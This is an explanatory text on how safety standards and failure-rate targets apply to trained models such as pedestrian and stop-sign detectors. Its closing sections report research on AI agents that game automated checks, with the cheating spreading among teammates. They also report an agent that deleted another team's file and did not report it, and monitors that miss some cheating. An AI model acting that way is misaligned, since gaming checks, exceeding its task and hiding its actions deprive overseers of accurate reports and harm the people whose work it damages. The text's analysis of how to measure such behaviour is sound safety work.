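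| Check | In the pressure shutdown | In the pedestrian detector | Possible replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing requirements to code | Leads to the line with the 10 bar limit | Leads to the whole network | Requirements for the training and test data |
| Tests at boundaries | 9.9 and 10.1 bar | No known boundary | Stated operating conditions and robustness tests |
| Statement coverage | Exposes untested logic | Nearly complete after one picture | Coverage of road conditions by the test pictures |
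| Code review | Can reveal a limit of 100 bar | Reveals only faults in the arithmetic | Tests on new pictures and monitoring in use |

Tools that explain a model's answers restore some of this. LIME, for example, shows how a model arrived at an output under particular conditions. This could help an engineer investigate why the model missed a particular pedestrian, but there are far too many conditions to review them all. Morikawa and Matsubara rated four such techniques against four development activities and judged none fully adequate for any of them, though their judgements were brief and they ran no experiments.

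They also cite a table in the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 that does not recommend AI for correcting faults, because such AI reconfigures itself while it runs. That reason does not apply to a detector whose parameters stay fixed once the car leaves the factory.

### What developers can check instead

Developers can write requirements for the data, such as pictures of at least 2,000 different wheelchair users, with a fifth of the pictures taken at night and two people labelling each one separately. An assessor can check whether the data meets these requirements. Comparing the two sets of labels would expose a careless labeller, but it would miss a wrong instruction to mark wheelchairs as vehicles if both labellers followed it.

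They can also state the conditions in which the car may rely on the detector, such as German roads in daylight. This limit partly makes up for the missing specification. The car then has to detect when it leaves those conditions, which is easy when it crosses a national border but hard when people are wearing unfamiliar clothing.

Robustness tests darken, blur or shift a picture and check that the model's answer stays the same. They are good at finding answers that depend on trivial details, but a detector that consistently misses wheelchair users will pass, because its answer does not change.

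The last replacement is a separate monitor that checks the model during use. Morikawa and Matsubara explain that if the monitor is sufficiently independent, developers can treat the model as not safety-related and build the monitor to the SIL that the model would have needed. This would work well for the pressure vessel. A company could let a trained model control the feed and keep the ordinary shutdown, so that the model's errors would affect only how often the shutdown has to act. If the model lost control of the pressure three times as often as the ordinary control system, the shutdown would have to meet SIL 3. The pedestrian detector is much harder to monitor, because a monitor that could recognise a missed pedestrian would have to detect pedestrians.

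### Three classes of AI technology

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report known as TR 5469, sorts AI technologies by how far existing safety standards can cover them:

- Engineers can develop and review a class I technology under the existing standards.
- The existing standards do not fully cover class II, but engineers can identify additional methods that give it the necessary properties.
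- For class III, engineers cannot identify such methods.

The pedestrian detector is class II at best. TR 5469 also grades how a system uses the technology, since a model that makes a safety decision poses more risk than one that helps engineers design an ordinary controller. For technologies that cannot comply directly, it divides the work into three stages and discusses how to derive acceptance criteria for each. TR 5469 is a technical report, so it contains no binding requirements, and developers have to work out their own numerical criteria.

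The third edition of IEC 61508 adopts these classes, and the draft of Part 4 defines them (IEC, 2025). According to BSI's *BS EN IEC 61508-1 ED3*, the 2025 draft of Part 1 covers class I, and covers class II if developers also follow a companion specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. The draft's scope does not list class III. According to a note, the SIL concept can apply to the hardware that runs all three classes. A designer could therefore calculate a failure rate for the processor that runs a class III model but have no accepted way to assess the model itself.

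The draft of Part 3, which covers software, is less clear. The scope in BSI's *BS EN IEC 61508-3 ED3* names all three classes in one garbled sentence and mentions TS 22440 only in a note. IEC (2026) lists new requirements for regression testing (repeating earlier tests after a change) among the main changes to this part. These requirements would be useful for retrained models.

The final vote on Part 3 and the vote on Part 1 both closed in November 2026, but TS 22440 may take longer. ISO/IEC closed the comment period on a committee draft of TS 22440's third part, which contains examples, on 11 April 2026. IEC's numerical targets still apply to whole safety functions, and the drafts' scopes include no separate failure rate for a trained model.

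The car and aviation industries have their own documents on AI. ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, on AI in road vehicles, in December 2024. EASA opened a consultation on detailed proposals for trustworthy AI in November 2025, and a joint EUROCAE and SAE group has worked on ED-324/ARP6983, a process standard for aircraft products that use machine learning. The established numerical targets in these industries, ISO 26262's hardware limits and aviation's 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, are not targets for trained models.

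### A numerical target for a stop-sign detector

Since even a correctly built model makes errors, somebody has to decide how many are acceptable, which is a question about rates.

In *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022) propose holding data-driven components to the kind of probabilistic target that standards already set for safety functions. They argue that leftover systematic faults contribute to a function's real failure rate, whether or not anyone counts them. Ladkin and Littlewood made the same argument about ordinary software. Kläs and colleagues think it applies especially well to trained models, because leftover faults are likely and engineers have sophisticated methods for estimating how often they will take effect. Developers would still have to show separately that they have reduced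 errors as far as reasonably practicable.

Their example is a car that must stop at stop signs. A dangerous failure occurs when the model reports no sign where there is one and the component does not flag the answer as doubtful. The target is a probability of 0.002, with 99.99% confidence. In a test on 100,000 pictures of stop signs, the model must miss fewer than 149. (At 200 misses, the observed rate would equal the target, with no allowance for luck.)

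They then extend the calculation beyond the test:

probability of a dangerous failure ≤ p × (1 − o − d) + o × (1 − g)

Here p is the upper limit on the miss rate from the test and o is the chance that the car is outside the intended conditions, where the formula assumes that the model always fails. The component flags a share d of the misses, and the car notices a share g of the cases outside the intended conditions. With o = 0.0005, d = 0.30 and g = 0.495, the test has to show

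p ≤ (0.002 − 0.0005 × 0.505) ÷ (1 − 0.0005 − 0.30) ≈ 0.0025

The following table adds these factors one at a time. The last column assumes that one label in 1,000 is wrong and that every wrong label hides a miss.

| Included in the calculation | Miss rate the test must rule out exceeding | The same, with label errors |
|---|---|---|
| Test result only | 0.0020 | 0.0010 |
| Use outside the intended conditions | 0.0015 | 0.0005 |
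| Warnings about doubtful answers | 0.0021 | 0.0011 |
| GPS check that the car is still in Germany | 0.0025 | 0.0015 |

Writing it out this way lets anyone see which factors matter. In this example, label errors hurt more than the GPS check helps. With the test result alone, they reduce the permitted number of misses from 148 to 63.

The weakest input is o, which usually depends partly on expert judgement. If o were 0.002 and the car could not detect it, o alone would take up the whole target, so even a model that passed the test with no misses would be unacceptable. Kläs and colleagues are also reluctant to quantify the performance of general-purpose detectors of unfamiliar pictures, because nobody has a representative sample of such pictures. Their figures are illustrative, and they had not yet tried the method on real products.

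A target of 0.002 falls within SIL 2 only in low-demand mode, which doesn't apply here because a car has to recognize stop signs so often. If the car passes one stop sign an hour, it misses one every 500 hours on average, a rate 200 times the SIL 1 limit in high-demand mode. Kläs and colleagues note that not every missed sign creates a hazard, because the car can combine several sources of information. For the function to reach even SIL 1, the other sources would have to catch more than 199 of every 200 missed signs.

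### Changing inputs, rare events and retraining

A measured miss rate becomes less reliable as the world changes. Kläs and colleagues let o grow with time because signs get new designs and new kinds of vehicle appear. The mix of familiar cases can change too. Suppose a pedestrian detector misses 2% of people on scooters and 0.08% of everyone else. If scooter riders go from 1% to 5% of the people in its view, its overall miss rate rises from 0.10% to 0.18%, even though the detector is the same and no new kinds of people have appeared.

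Rare events are a fairly weak objection to measuring a detector's miss rate by testing, at least for a modest target. An object that appears once in a million encounters has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a test of 100,000, but always missing it adds only 0.000001 to the miss rate. Always missing 1,000 such kinds of object would add 0.001, but about 100 of these objects would then appear in the test, and the measured miss rate would include them.

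Testing a trained model against a strict failure-rate target takes too long to be practical. By the 3/p rule, showing with about 95% confidence that a model meets a limit of 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour takes 300 million hours without one. Conservative Bayesian inference does little to reduce this figure, because it relies on a prior belief that the program may have no faults, which is implausible for a pedestrian detector.

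Retraining produces a new version with new parameters, so the old version's test results do not apply to it. Repeating a test on recorded pictures is quick, since 100,000 pictures take 33 minutes at 50 a second. Finding new pictures is harder. Kläs and colleagues require test data that developers did not use to build the model, and developers who study the misses from one test and retrain on similar pictures have in effect used that test set to build the model.

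Model updates are a bigger problem for evidence from the road. A fleet of 1,000 cars, each driven for an hour a day, would need about eight years to collect the three million failure-free hours that support SIL 2 in continuous mode. If the company updated the model every three months, the fleet would collect only about 90,000 hours on each version.

### Ten missed frames in a row

A car's camera takes many pictures each second, so one missed frame does little harm. Suppose that a pedestrian detector misses 1 frame in 1,000 and that the car fails to brake in time only after ten misses in a row. If the misses are independent, the probability is

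(10⁻³)¹⁰ = 10⁻³⁰

No safety standard asks for anything close to this, and the number is almost certainly wrong. Ten successive frames show the same person in the same clothes and the same light. Let s be the share of missed frames that comes from people whom the detector misses in every frame. Then

probability of ten misses ≈ s × 10⁻³ + ((1 − s) × 10⁻³)¹⁰

| Share of misses from people the detector never sees | Probability of ten misses in a row |
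|---|---|
| None | 10⁻³⁰ |
| One in a million | 10⁻⁹ |
| 1% | 10⁻⁵ |
| 50% | 5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| All | 10⁻³ |

The β-factor model also applies here, with frames in place of valves. The detector misses 1 frame in 1,000 in every row of the table, so an engineer who measures only that rate cannot tell whether the probability of missing every frame in a sequence is 10⁻³⁰ or 10⁻³.

The number of people in the test therefore matters more than the number of frames. If a detector handles 100,000 independent frames without a miss, the 3/p rule gives a limit of 0.00003 per frame. If those frames show only 1,000 people, and the detector detects each person either always or never, the limit is 0.003 per person, a hundred times weaker. Kläs and colleagues mention correlation within the data as a threat to their estimates, but their formula does not correct for it.

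### Errors that several models share

Morikawa and Matsubara suggest using three or more models with different designs, training data and development teams. They think that if the models work independently, engineers could treat a simultaneous error as what ISO 26262 calls a safe fault, which needs no further measures. If three independent models each miss one pedestrian in 1,000, all three would miss the same pedestrian only once in a billion encounters.

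Knight and Leveson's experiment and its 2026 repetition with AI coding agents are good reasons to doubt that the models' misses are independent, although both used a geometry problem rather than pictures. A child behind a parked van is hard for any model to see through a camera. If only 10% of the people each model misses were also missed by the other two, the joint miss rate would be 10⁻⁴, or 100,000 times the rate for independent misses. A different kind of sensor would help more than a fourth model with the same view.

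Language models that work in teams can also copy one another's errors. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on reward hacking, which means cheating on a task to pass an automated check. The experiments used 20,111 agents based on six models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing a teammate cheat, and 94% did if the check had accepted the teammate's work. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A company that measured how often single agents cheat and multiplied those probabilities for a team would greatly underestimate the chance of several agents cheating.

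### Cheating in 0.8% of runs

In December 2026, the AI security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes cheating rates for 20 models. Gray Swan runs each model as an agent in 25 scenarios and averages the share of runs in which it cheats. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the rates range from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one case, an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

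Like the trip program's PFD, the 0.8% rate depends on the operational profile, which here means the scenarios Gray Swan's researchers wrote and the equal weight each one gets. A model that cheats in 20% of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24 would also score 0.8%. A company whose work resembles that one scenario would see cheating in 20% of its runs, and another company might see none.

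The sample is also small. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, and Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8%. Some cheating may also go undetected. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) treats the cheating rates from its own, different tests as lower bounds because its automated monitor can miss cases.

Comparisons between models are more reliable, because every model faces the same scenarios. The worst rate is nearly 80 times the best, and a gap that large would probably remain if the tasks changed, but the smaller gap between Claude Opus 5.5 (4.1%) and Gemini 4 Neon (8.0%) might not.

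Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, quotes the view that such cheating is a warning about higher-stakes settings. That may well be true of a model's general tendencies, but 0.8% is not a failure rate for those settings. To measure that rate, a company would have to draw tasks at random from its own work, run the model with the same tools and teammates it will have in service, and check every run for cheating. By the 3/p rule, about 375 independent runs with no cheating would support an upper limit of 0.8% on the rate for that version of the model.
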